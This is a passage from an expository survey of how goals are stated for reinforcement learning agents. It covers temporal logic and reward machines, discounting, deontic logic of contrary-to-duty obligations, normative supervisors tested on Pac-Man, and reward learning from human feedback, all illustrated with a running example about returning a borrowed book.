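If Ann borrows two books, returning one of them satisfies the first formula, so each book needs its own statements. The formula also has no deadline, so she could keep a book for fifty years before returning it. If Ben wants it back within 14 days, "F hands over" has to become "X hands over, or X X hands over, or …", with 14 terms.

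### From a formula to a probability

A program can translate any LTL formula into an *automaton*, which is like a reward machine without the rewards. The automaton for Ann's promise has the same two states as before, "nothing owed" and "return owed".

For a finite history, the automaton's last state determines whether the history satisfies the formula. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, though the automaton is often small in practice. They also note that LTL for finite histories can't express every pattern that a finite automaton can check. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a switch was flipped an even number of times, but no formula can express this requirement.

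An endless history has no last state, so whether the automaton accepts it depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. Ann keeps her promises if the automaton visits "nothing owed" infinitely often. If it eventually stays in "return owed" forever, there is a book she never returned. Conditions that a finite automaton can check on endless histories are called *ω-regular*, and they include everything that LTL can express.

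The automaton runs alongside the world in a product MDP, and the agent's goal is to maximise the probability that the history satisfies the formula. If Ann borrows one book and returns it with probability 0.9, her policy scores 0.9. If she keeps borrowing with the same chance of returning each book, the probability that she has returned them all falls to about 0.003 percent after 100 loans and tends to zero. She gets no credit for the 90 or so books she did return, and after the first book she never returns, all her options score zero, so the formula can't be used to choose between them.

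### Why discounting gets "eventually" wrong

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need rewards, so researchers translate temporal logic formulas into rewards. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) require any policy that maximises the reward to also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This must hold whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, since the designer usually doesn't know them.

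They prove that no discounted reward meets this requirement, even for a simple "eventually" goal. Suppose Ann can post the book, in which case it reaches Ben the next day with probability 0.95 and is otherwise lost for good. Or she can wait until she runs into him, which has a 1 percent chance of happening each day. Waiting satisfies "eventually returned" with probability 1, and posting with probability 0.95. But with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 when Ben gets the book, posting is worth 0.855 and waiting about 0.08.

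A discount factor of 0.9996 would make waiting better, but not if the daily chance of meeting Ben were 0.01 percent. For any discount factor chosen in advance, a small enough daily chance makes posting look better.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help. Any reward that works, history-dependent or not, must make reaching the goal at once worth more than never reaching it, by some margin. Discounting makes everything after a certain step worth less than half that margin. If the slow route almost never reaches the goal before that step, its value is close to that of never getting there, so a fast route that nearly always succeeds has a higher value.

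Whether this counts against discounting is debatable. If the daily chance is 0.01 percent, Ann would wait 27 years on average, and Ben would surely prefer her to post the book. The formula treats all delays alike, whereas discounting is one way to take their length into account.

The other standard way to combine rewards is to take their long-run average per step, called the *average reward*. Suppose a reward machine outputs 0 each day until Ben has the book and 1 each day afterwards. Its long-run average is 1 if he ever gets the book and 0 if he doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula. For "always" goals, Alur and colleagues swap the two rewards, so the machine outputs 1 until something goes wrong and 0 afterwards.

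This is harder for goals such as "visit your mother again and again", or G F visits. Suppose the machine's only input is whether Ann visits. If she visits rarely enough, her average reward is almost the same as if she never went. The machine may therefore give a higher average reward to a plan with a 99 percent chance of daily visits and a 1 percent chance of none than to a plan that guarantees a visit every ten years, although only the second is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states could do better.

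### Visiting the petrol station exactly once

It can, as Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They first show that such a machine needs its memory. A car on a road can stay there or drive to a petrol station, from which it returns to the road. Its goal is to visit the station exactly once:

(not petrol) U (petrol and X G not petrol)

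Suppose a Markov reward gives *r* for each step on which the car stays on the road. A car that visits the station once and then stays on the road forever has a long-run average reward of *r*, because the two steps of the trip don't affect the long-run average. A car that always stays on the road and never visits the station also averages *r*. So if the first car's policy is optimal, the second's is too, even though it never achieves the goal, and this is true even when every transition probability is known.

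A reward machine solves the problem with three states, which record whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It outputs 1 on every step in the one-visit state and 0 otherwise, so only a car that visits exactly once has an average reward of 1.

If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it is in a part of the product MDP where it could keep satisfying the formula forever, an agent that has to keep visiting a room could collect the reward while standing in the corridor outside. Le and colleagues avoid this by constructing a machine that picks one cycle of moves that satisfies the formula and stops giving rewards if the agent leaves the cycle. Picking a cycle requires knowing which moves are possible. If the designer doesn't know this, the machine records every transition the agent has made and updates the cycle when the agent makes a new one.

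Such a record takes a lot of memory. The petrol example has two places, three automaton states and two actions, so there are 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 conceivable transitions and 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) conceivable records, though most could never occur. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

Le and colleagues also prove that a program can learn an optimal policy *in the limit*. It solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round *k*, and solves each more accurately than the last. From some round on, nearly every policy it finds also maximises the average reward, and the expected number of rounds that fail is finite. In Ann's choice between posting and waiting, the discount factor is high enough only from about round 1,900. But she could calculate that round only if she knew her daily chance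 of meeting Ben, and the program doesn't detect when it has reached it.

### What finitely many tries can teach

Yang and colleagues prove that no program can avoid this uncertainty. They use the standard of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which requires a program, for any ε and δ, to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps this takes may depend only on ε, δ, the formula and the size of the environment. They prove that a program can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the history satisfies it.

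Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose Ann can leave the book for Ben in a red box or a blue one. Each day, there is a probability *p* that someone empties the box she has chosen. Ben empties one box and a thief empties the other, but she doesn't know which is which. Ben is certain to get the book eventually if she always uses his box, and will never get it if she always uses the thief's.

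Suppose she can practise for N days. The probability that nobody comes in that time is (1 − p)ᴺ. If nobody comes, she can only guess, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time in both environments. In at least one of them, she therefore ends up with the wrong box with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, she needs 16 days if *p* is 0.1, 161 days if it is 0.01, and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. She doesn't know *p*, so no number of days is guaranteed to be enough.

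Discounted rewards avoid the problem because successes that take a long time hardly count. With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, even Ben's box is worth less than 0.01, so choosing the thief's box loses almost no value.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, they find a stretch of history that can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. They then build a pair of environments in which the agent repeats that stretch until it exits to either success or failure. For a finitary formula, the problem reduces to maximising a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms exist.

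A deadline alone does not make Ann's promise finitary:

| Goal | Can a finite history settle that she succeeded? | Can it settle that she failed? | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| return this book eventually | yes | no | no |
| return every book eventually | no | no | no |
| return every book within 14 days | no | yes | no |
| return every book borrowed this year within 14 days | yes | yes | yes |

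No matter how long Ann has kept to the third goal, she could still miss the next deadline. Whether she meets the fourth goal is settled after at most 379 days.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all environments, and many real environments are easier. But the difficulty also appeared when Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on their pair of environments, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed far more steps when *p* was smaller.

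Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. If Ann knows that *p* is at least 0.01, then 161 days are enough. She could also use a method that reports how close its policy is to the best one, though in the worst case the report is uninformative. Or she could weaken the formula, for example by discounting "eventually" so that a very late return counts for little.

More recent work has tried to make learning from formulas more practical. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, argues that earlier methods with guarantees need too much experience and have settings that nobody knows how to choose. Shao's method provably finds the optimal policy, and it learned from less experience than existing methods. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still implies that no limit on the experience it needs can hold in every environment.

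Umili and colleagues instead remove the need for a ready-made labelling function. In one of their tasks, the agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then reach a door without touching lava. The agent is given the formula for the task but has to learn what a gem looks like from images and rewards. It did better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory.

### What each way of stating goals leaves out

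Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating goals. For each ordered pair, they worked out whether the first can produce, in every environment, every ranking of policies that the second can. LTL, average reward and discounted reward machines can each express something that the other two cannot.

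Discounted rewards can't represent a value that jumps when the policy changes slightly. Suppose Ann has promised never to sell Ben's book, and each day she sells it with probability α. If α is above zero, she is bound to sell it eventually, so the formula G not sells has probability 1 when α is 0 and probability 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 for each day she still has the book gives the same values if we take its long-run average. If we instead discount that reward with γ = 0.9, the return is 10 when α is 0 and 9.91 when α is 0.001. Under any discounted reward, the return approaches its value at α = 0 as α shrinks, so no discounted reward can rank α = 0 first and all the other policies equal.

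A definite history either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so a formula can't put three such histories in strict order. Ann's utilities were 1 for keeping the gift, 0.6 for returning it and 0 for keeping the borrowed book, but a formula has to treat returning the gift as equal to one of the others.

Average reward is unaffected by temporary differences. It can depend on where the book ends up, but returning a loan and returning a gift give the same average because Ben ends up with the book either way. This is partly because the average rewards compared here are Markov and don't use the reward machines of Le and colleagues. A reward machine with discounting can match all of Ann's utilities.

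Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that depend on the current state of the world, which excludes Ann's best policy of returning loans and keeping gifts. The failures they found carry over to policies with memory, since a method that can't rank some policies correctly can't correctly rank a larger set that includes them. Some of the successes don't carry over. For state-based policies, a ranking based on how often each transition occurs can match any reward machine. But suppose a coin decides whether Ben lends or gives Ann the book. Each transition then occurs equally often whether Ann returns loans and keeps gifts or does the reverse, so a ranking based on those frequencies can't distinguish the two policies, although a reward machine can.

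The most expressive methods in the comparison are hard to use. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that any function of the whole history is a function of a single discounted return, if we choose the rewards so that no two histories have the same return. With γ = 0.1, we could give 1 for a promise, 2 for a gift, 3 for handing the book over and 4 for keeping it. A return of 1.3 then means "promise, then hand over". This works in theory, but long histories need more digits than a computer can store. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise the most expressive kinds of goal in general.

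Abel and Ho think researchers choosing how to state goals should weigh what each method can express against how easy it is to compute with. Average rewards, for example, can express goals that discounted ones can't, but are harder to optimise. How easily goals combine also matters. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that takes one detour to collect a blue cheese on its way to a big one, and a different detour to collect a pink one. If we average the two routes, the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. We have to combine the goals before finding the best route, and in LTL we can combine them by joining two formulas with "and".

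Two statements of the same goal can also differ in usefulness. In Abel and Ho's example, "cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", since choosing one dish is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Ben could check a one-line formula for Ann's promise without knowing anything about rewards, but most learning programs would need the machine.

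## What should an agent do after breaking a rule?

Suppose Ann has promised to return Ben's book by Friday, and on Thursday she leaves it on a train. She can no longer keep the promise, but most people would say that she should now apologise and buy Ben another copy. Her new duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies only after someone has violated another obligation. Ross's duties of reparation and many laws have this form. Such obligations have troubled logicians for more than sixty years, and they cause similar trouble for anyone designing a reward function.

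### The standard logic of obligation

*Deontic logic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it, studies how notions such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" affect what follows from what. Write O p for "it ought to be that *p*". Then *p* is forbidden if O(not p), and permitted if it is not forbidden. In the standard system, O p is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which all goes as it should. Three principles follow:

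- If O p and O(if p then q), then O q.
- If *p* logically implies *q*, then O p implies O q.
- O p and O(not p) are never both true.

Nobody breaks a promise in an ideal world, so it is hard to express in this system what Ann should do after breaking one.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed the difficulty in 1963 with four sentences about a man we can call Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
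2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) requires a good formalisation to preserve both features. With *g* for going and *t* for telling, the first sentence is O g and the fourth is "not g". The other two each have two possible readings, depending on whether the O covers the whole conditional:

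| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| O(if g then t) | if not g, then O(not t) | contradiction |
| if g, then O t | if not g, then O(not t) | 2 follows from 4 |
| O(if g then t) | O(if not g then not t) | 3 follows from 1 |
| if g, then O t | O(if not g then not t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 |

In the first row, sentences 1 and 2 give O t, while 3 and 4 give O(not t). In the second row, sentence 2 is redundant because an ordinary "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. In the third row, Jones goes in every ideal world, so any sentence that begins "if he doesn't go" holds in all of them. Sentence 1 would therefore also imply that he ought to call if he doesn't go.

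Ann's case has the same structure. In an ideal world she returns the book and has nothing to apologise for, so she ought not to apologise, but in fact she ought to apologise because she has lost the book.

In 1984 James Forrester published a version that needs even fewer assumptions. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Murdering someone gently implies murdering him, so by the second principle Smith ought to murder Jones.

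### Four repairs

One repair is to specify when each obligation applies. Ann's obligation to return the book lasts until Friday, and from then on she ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists solutions of this kind among several families. This works for Ann because the apology comes after the broken promise, but it doesn't work for Smith because his murder and his gentleness happen at the same time.

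Another is to make obligation conditional. O(q | p) then means that *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. Suppose we rank Ann's possibilities like this:

1. She returns the book and has nothing to apologise for.
2. She loses it, apologises and replaces it.
3. She loses it and does nothing.

Ann ought to return the book, because she does so in the best world, and given that she has lost it she ought to replace it, because the second world is better than the third. Smith's case works the same way. On this account, we can no longer infer "she ought to apologise" from "given that she has lost it, she ought to apologise" and "she has lost it". If we could, the contradiction would return, since she doesn't apologise in the best world. Yet on Saturday Ann wants to know what she ought to do, not what she ought to do under some condition. The ranking also needs a source, and *Deontically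 Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) warns of a circle in which obligations depend on which histories are best, and which histories are best depends only on the obligations.

*Defeasible* deontic logic allows rules with exceptions. It has strict rules, rules that normally hold, and *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but not establish one. If Ben tells Ann to keep the book, for example, that defeats her duty to return it. A ranking of rules settles conflicts. For violations, the computer scientist Guido Governatori uses chains such as

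return the book ⊗ replace it

where ⊗ means roughly "or, failing that, make up for it by". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, calls a situation *weakly compliant* if someone has broken the first duty but carried out the second. This suits the book but not the murder, since "don't murder ⊗ murder gently" would make a gentle murder weakly compliant. Governatori accepts that some secondary duties don't compensate for anything, so somebody has to decide which ones do.

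*Input/output logic*, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, treats rules as neither true nor false. Each rule pairs a condition with an obligation. From the facts, we derive the obligations whose conditions are met, except those the facts rule out. From "the book is lost", we get "apologise" but not "return it". *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly requires obligations to be consistent with the facts. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the duty Ann broke, even though breaking that duty is why she should apologise.

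### "Returned or replaced"

The same difficulty arises in linear temporal logic. There are two obvious ways to add Ann's second duty to the first. We can accept either act, as in G (promises → F (hands over or makes amends)), or require both "she returns the book" and "if she doesn't, she makes amends".

| History | Returned or made amends | Returned, and made amends if not |
|---|---|---|
| returns the book | satisfied | satisfied |
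| loses it, makes amends | satisfied | violated |
| loses it, does nothing | violated | violated |

If the duties to return the book and to replace it are joined with "or", replacing the book is as good as returning it. If they are joined with "and", Ann has no reason to replace the book after failing to return it, because she has already broken the combined rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, describe the second problem as the primary obligation subsuming the other one.

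A further objection from Governatori concerns permission. The example is a privacy law with three sections. The first bans collecting personal information without a court order. Under the second, destroying such information unread makes up for collecting it illegally. The third bans collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

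In the translation Governatori tried, "forbidden" becomes "never happens" and "permitted" becomes "happens at some point". The company collected personal information and made up for it, so under the formulas that collection is permitted, and therefore the medical collection is too. The company's history satisfies every formula. He thinks the same will happen in any logic where an act is permitted if it occurs in some acceptable history, because a history with a repaired violation is acceptable.

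He adds that his example shows only that one translation fails. Someone could still describe the compliant histories in temporal logic, but would first have to do all the legal reasoning needed to identify them. *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016) replies to the broader claim that temporal logic can't express norms at all.

### A machine that remembers the broken promise

Unlike a formula, a reward machine can output more than two values, so it can keep the ranking. It needs a third state, "amends owed", besides "nothing owed" and "return owed". If Ann misses the deadline, she gets a penalty of *p* and the machine moves to "amends owed". If she then makes amends, it returns to "nothing owed" with no further penalty. If she doesn't, she gets a penalty of *q* and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and both penalties equal to 1, the discounted return is 0 if she returns the book on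 time, −0.9 if she breaks the promise and makes amends, and −1.71 if she breaks it and does nothing.

Any positive penalties give this order. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) notes the same about its own weights, since breaking both duties always costs more than breaking only the first, but adds that several interacting rules require more careful choices. So does temptation. Suppose Ann hasn't lost the book but wants to keep it, which is worth 3 to her, and that buying Ben another copy would cost her 2:

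| *p* | *q* | Returns it | Keeps it, makes amends | Keeps it, does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.53 |

In the first row she keeps the book and does nothing. In the second she keeps it and pays for another copy, as if the promise had given her an option to buy. In the third she returns it. For the right order, *q* must be above 2, the cost of making amends, and *p* must be above 1.2.

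Encouraging amends with a positive reward would be a mistake. In the version without temptation, suppose the machine gives Ann 2 for making amends instead of a penalty for failing to. Breaking the promise and then apologising has a return of −0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.72, which is higher than the return for keeping it.

### Checking each action

A different approach leaves the reward alone and checks the agent's actions against a list of rules while it runs. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, place a reasoning program, the *normative supervisor*, between the part of an agent that recognises the situation and the policy that chooses an action. At each step:

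1. The agent sends the supervisor the current situation and a list of possible actions.
2. The supervisor translates the situation and the rules into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes those actions, and the policy chooses the best of the rest.

If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil by scoring each action. It assumes the action is obligatory, then subtracts the number of rules that would be defeated from the number that would apply. It selects the action with the highest score, and the policy breaks ties.

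Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player scores 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only while a special "power pellet" has made the ghosts "scared". The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. The agent can't observe "eating" directly, so further rules define it. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could end up in the cell to the north. The researchers trained an agent on 250 games without any rules and tested it on 1,000 games under each set:

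| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| don't eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The supervisor nearly eliminated ghost-eating without reducing the share of games won. In most of the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts, with no permitted move.

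The researchers tested a contrary-to-duty rule in a case where every available action risked eating a ghost. The rule was that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Moving east or west would break both this rule and the ban on eating ghosts, while stopping would break only the ban, so the supervisor recommended stopping.

Another version dropped the ban for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. In this version, Pac-Man broke the rule in 55 of the 1,000 games, compared with at most 43 under the plain ban, and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers think the points from the extra ghosts taught the agent to get into situations where it couldn't avoid eating one. A difference of 12 games could be chance, but the worry is reasonable because a rule that lapses after the first violation makes that violation more attractive.

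The last row of the table shows a weakness of separating the rules from the learning. The policy still recommended moves towards the power pellets, the supervisor removed them, and the best remaining action was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. The supervisor also checks only the next action, so it would not stop Ann from lending Ben's book to a cousin who is about to emigrate unless someone had written a rule against that.

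*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training to punish each forbidden action. This worked in a simplified Pac-Man game whatever the size of the punishment. But if every forbidden action gets the same punishment, the agent has no reason to prefer an action that breaks one rule to an action that breaks two. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) instead counts violations to deal with contrary-to-duty obligations.

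### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which an authority adds its own rewards to those of a learning agent. The method is named after the *restraining bolt*, a device that makes robots obey in the Star Wars films. The authority writes temporal logic formulas about features of the world that interest it, which need not be the features the agent uses, and attaches a reward to each formula. Automata for the formulas run alongside the agent, much as in a reward machine.

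Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found a flaw in rewarding compliance with conditional rules. An agent satisfies "If you are at a tree, don't cut it" at every step away from trees, so it earns the reward even when the rule doesn't apply. In their example, a merchant collects ore and wood to sell at a market and has to pass through an area with bandits. With γ = 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 to make the merchant give up the wood. But if the reward exceeds 60.0, the merchant does better to stay among the bandits and keep collecting the reward, so no reward makes it both give up the wood and leave the bandits.

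Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, as the machine for Ann's promise does. They also give each rule its own penalty, which solves the problem of the single formula. In one test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, if attacked in one, hand over its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). It could not avoid the first dangerous area, and it gave up its goods there. It then avoided the second area, although it could have collected more on that route. This worked only because the automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise the merchant would have kept receiving the penalty for the first violation, and entering the second area would not have added to it.

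The researchers chose the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to calculate the smallest penalties that enforce a given order of priority among rules. For the merchant's two rules they are 2.9 and 67.7. The second is larger because giving up the goods loses more reward than taking a detour, not because fighting is a worse offence. Ann's smallest penalties, 1.2 and 2, differ for the same reason. With penalties calculated this way, the best policy is guaranteed to minimise violations of the first rule, then of the second, and so on. Calculating them for another pair of rules in the same small world took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

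Giving rules strict priority also works badly when actions carry risk. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, note that a self-driving car whose first rule is to avoid collisions will stay in the garage. Their method allows slightly more violations of an important rule if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. It also replaces the exact calculation with a search, training neural networks under 100 different penalty settings.

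In the hardest test, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, was forbidden to eat ghosts, and had to stand still for a turn after eating one. The first two rules conflict, and the first had priority. Agents trained with the better of two standard algorithms failed to eat a ghost in time in 3 percent of games and ate 1.1 ghosts per game on average. They skipped the required pause only about three times in 1,000 games, while agents trained without the rules skipped it more than three times per game.

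### Mistaken labels and the authors of the rules

Like reward machines, all these methods depend on correct labels. In the 2022 experiments, Pac-Man and the blue ghost sometimes entered a cell with a power pellet at the same moment. The supervisor allowed the move because the ghost wasn't scared yet, but the pellet took effect before they collided, and Pac-Man ate the ghost.

Mistakes in detecting amends are especially harmful because they can remove the agent's reason to make amends. Suppose Ann has already broken her promise, *q* is 3, and a detector notices her amends with probability *d*. Making amends lowers her reward by 2 plus an expected penalty of 3(1 − *d*), and doing nothing lowers it by 3, so she should make amends only if *d* is above two-thirds. A larger penalty would give her more reason to make amends, but it would also punish her more whenever the detector missed them. The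 detector can also accept too little. If a text message that reads "sorry" is enough, she has no reason to buy the book.

Designers write the rules by hand in each of these systems, so people can read them, and a supervisor can apply new ones without retraining the agent. The Pac-Man researchers used the supervisor's records of violations to write extra rules that kept the agent away from places where it might get trapped. But Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to choose an agent's ethics, and note that norms differ between cultures and change over time. Even the rule about Ben's book requires someone to decide what counts as making amends. Ann may think a new paperback is enough, but Ben may disagree if the copy he lent her had his father's notes in the margins.

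## Can history-dependent values be learned from people?

Designers could avoid writing rules by hand if a program could learn them from people's judgements. In the most common method, people compare short pieces of an agent's behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that explain their choices. The program usually looks for a Markov reward, so it goes wrong when the choices depend on something the state omits. Newer methods also learn what to remember from the agent's history.

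### Learning rewards from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network gives every step a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person chooses the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

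Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. The program adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, while the agent learns to maximise those rewards. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for agents to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The probability formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is still commonly used, according to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026).

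A sum of single-step rewards is insensitive to the past in the ways described above. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a reward could depend on everything the agent has observed, and suggested a network with memory for such cases. Their own rewards depended only on the latest step, or on the last four screens in the Atari games.

Suppose that a rater compares two clips of Ann at the door. In one she hands over the book, and in the other she keeps it. The rater knows how Ann got the book, but the state doesn't record it. Ann borrowed the book in 70 percent of the comparisons and received it as a gift in the other 30 percent, and the rater always makes the ordinary judgement. To the program, these are identical pairs of clips with different answers. The best fit makes P equal to 0.7, so

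r(hand over) − r(keep) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

An agent that maximises this reward always hands the book over, so it returns every gift. More comparisons would give the same difference of 0.85. The rater is consistent, but the formula represents her as someone who mildly prefers handing books over and often makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, which raises the difference to about 0.96 but doesn't change what the agent does.

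The difference depends on how common loans are in the data, not on how much promises matter. If 70 percent of the cases were gifts, the agent would keep every loan. With equal numbers of loans and gifts, the two rewards would be equal and the agent would have no reason to get either case right.

*PrefMoE* (2026) notes that people's preferences often depend on context over time, and that most methods wrongly assume all the answers come from one coherent source. It combines several reward models to represent different ways of judging. This could help if some raters cared about promises and others didn't. But here one rater gives both answers, and the clips don't show which one applies.

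The problem is worse if the rater doesn't know about the promise either. A rater who sees only two seconds at the door can't consider what Ann said last week, so no method could learn the value of promises from those answers.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

People's feedback can depend on history even when their goal does not. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They gave feedback after every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it crossed the green cells ("bad"), took a detour ("alright") or took the best route ("good"), depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The feedback on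 the first step of that round was:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step from the same cell earned praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. If the groups were equally large, a Markov reward fitted to these numbers would assign the step a reward of about −6, which matches none of them.

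MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people reward improvement. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does. Suppose crossing the green cells is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright one and −4 for a good one. This explains the praise for the bad dogs but not why people punished alright dogs for behaving as before.

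MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that uses feedback to adjust the policy directly instead of treating the feedback as a reward. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With an older method, which treats feedback as examples of the reward, the robot sometimes forgot what it had learned. After many quick rewards for staying near a ball, a single further reward made the robot leave, because one reward was less than it had learned to predict. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

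Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested what people expect a learner to do with praise. A dog had to walk four steps along a path to a house without entering the garden. When 39 people rated single moves by different dogs, 36 gave feedback that would give a dog a net reward for walking in a loop. Sixteen people followed a pattern of rewarding any step onto the path, whichever way the dog was going. If each such step earns 1 and γ = 0.9, walking straight to the house is worth about 3.4, while pacing up and down the path forever is worth 10.

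In a further experiment, 180 people each taught one of six learning programs. Two of the programs treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct, and people taught them the whole task. The other four, which maximised the feedback, learned to stay on the path but didn't reliably go into the house, and their teachers didn't respond by praising the intermediate steps less. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes succeeded with all six programs, so the task was teachable.

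When Ben thanks Ann for returning a book, he may likewise be telling her that she did the right thing rather than giving her a reward to accumulate. But a program that interprets feedback this way can infer only the policies it considers possible. The programs of Ho and colleagues chose among at most 2,592 policies, all of which depended only on the current state. If the state recorded only the book's location, "return loans and keep gifts" would not be among the candidates.

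These experiments show that simply fitting a reward with memory to people's feedback is risky. Such a reward could match the dog trainers' ratings by scoring the detour as good when it follows bad behaviour. An agent that maximised it might cross the green cells first to be rewarded for improving, although every trainer wanted the best route from the start.

### Reward models with memory

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on a hidden state that changes at every step. A recurrent neural network learns how the hidden state changes and how it affects the reward. The training data are whole histories, each with a single score.

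Suppose Ann's four histories get her utilities as scores. Loans again make up 70 percent of cases, and she hands the book over half the time in each case. The Markov reward with the smallest squared error, without discounting, predicts:

| History | Score | Markov prediction |
|---|---|---|
| promise, then hands it over | 1 | 0.79 |
| promise, then keeps it | 0 | 0.21 |
| gift, then hands it over | 0.6 | 1.09 |
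| gift, then keeps it | 1 | 0.51 |

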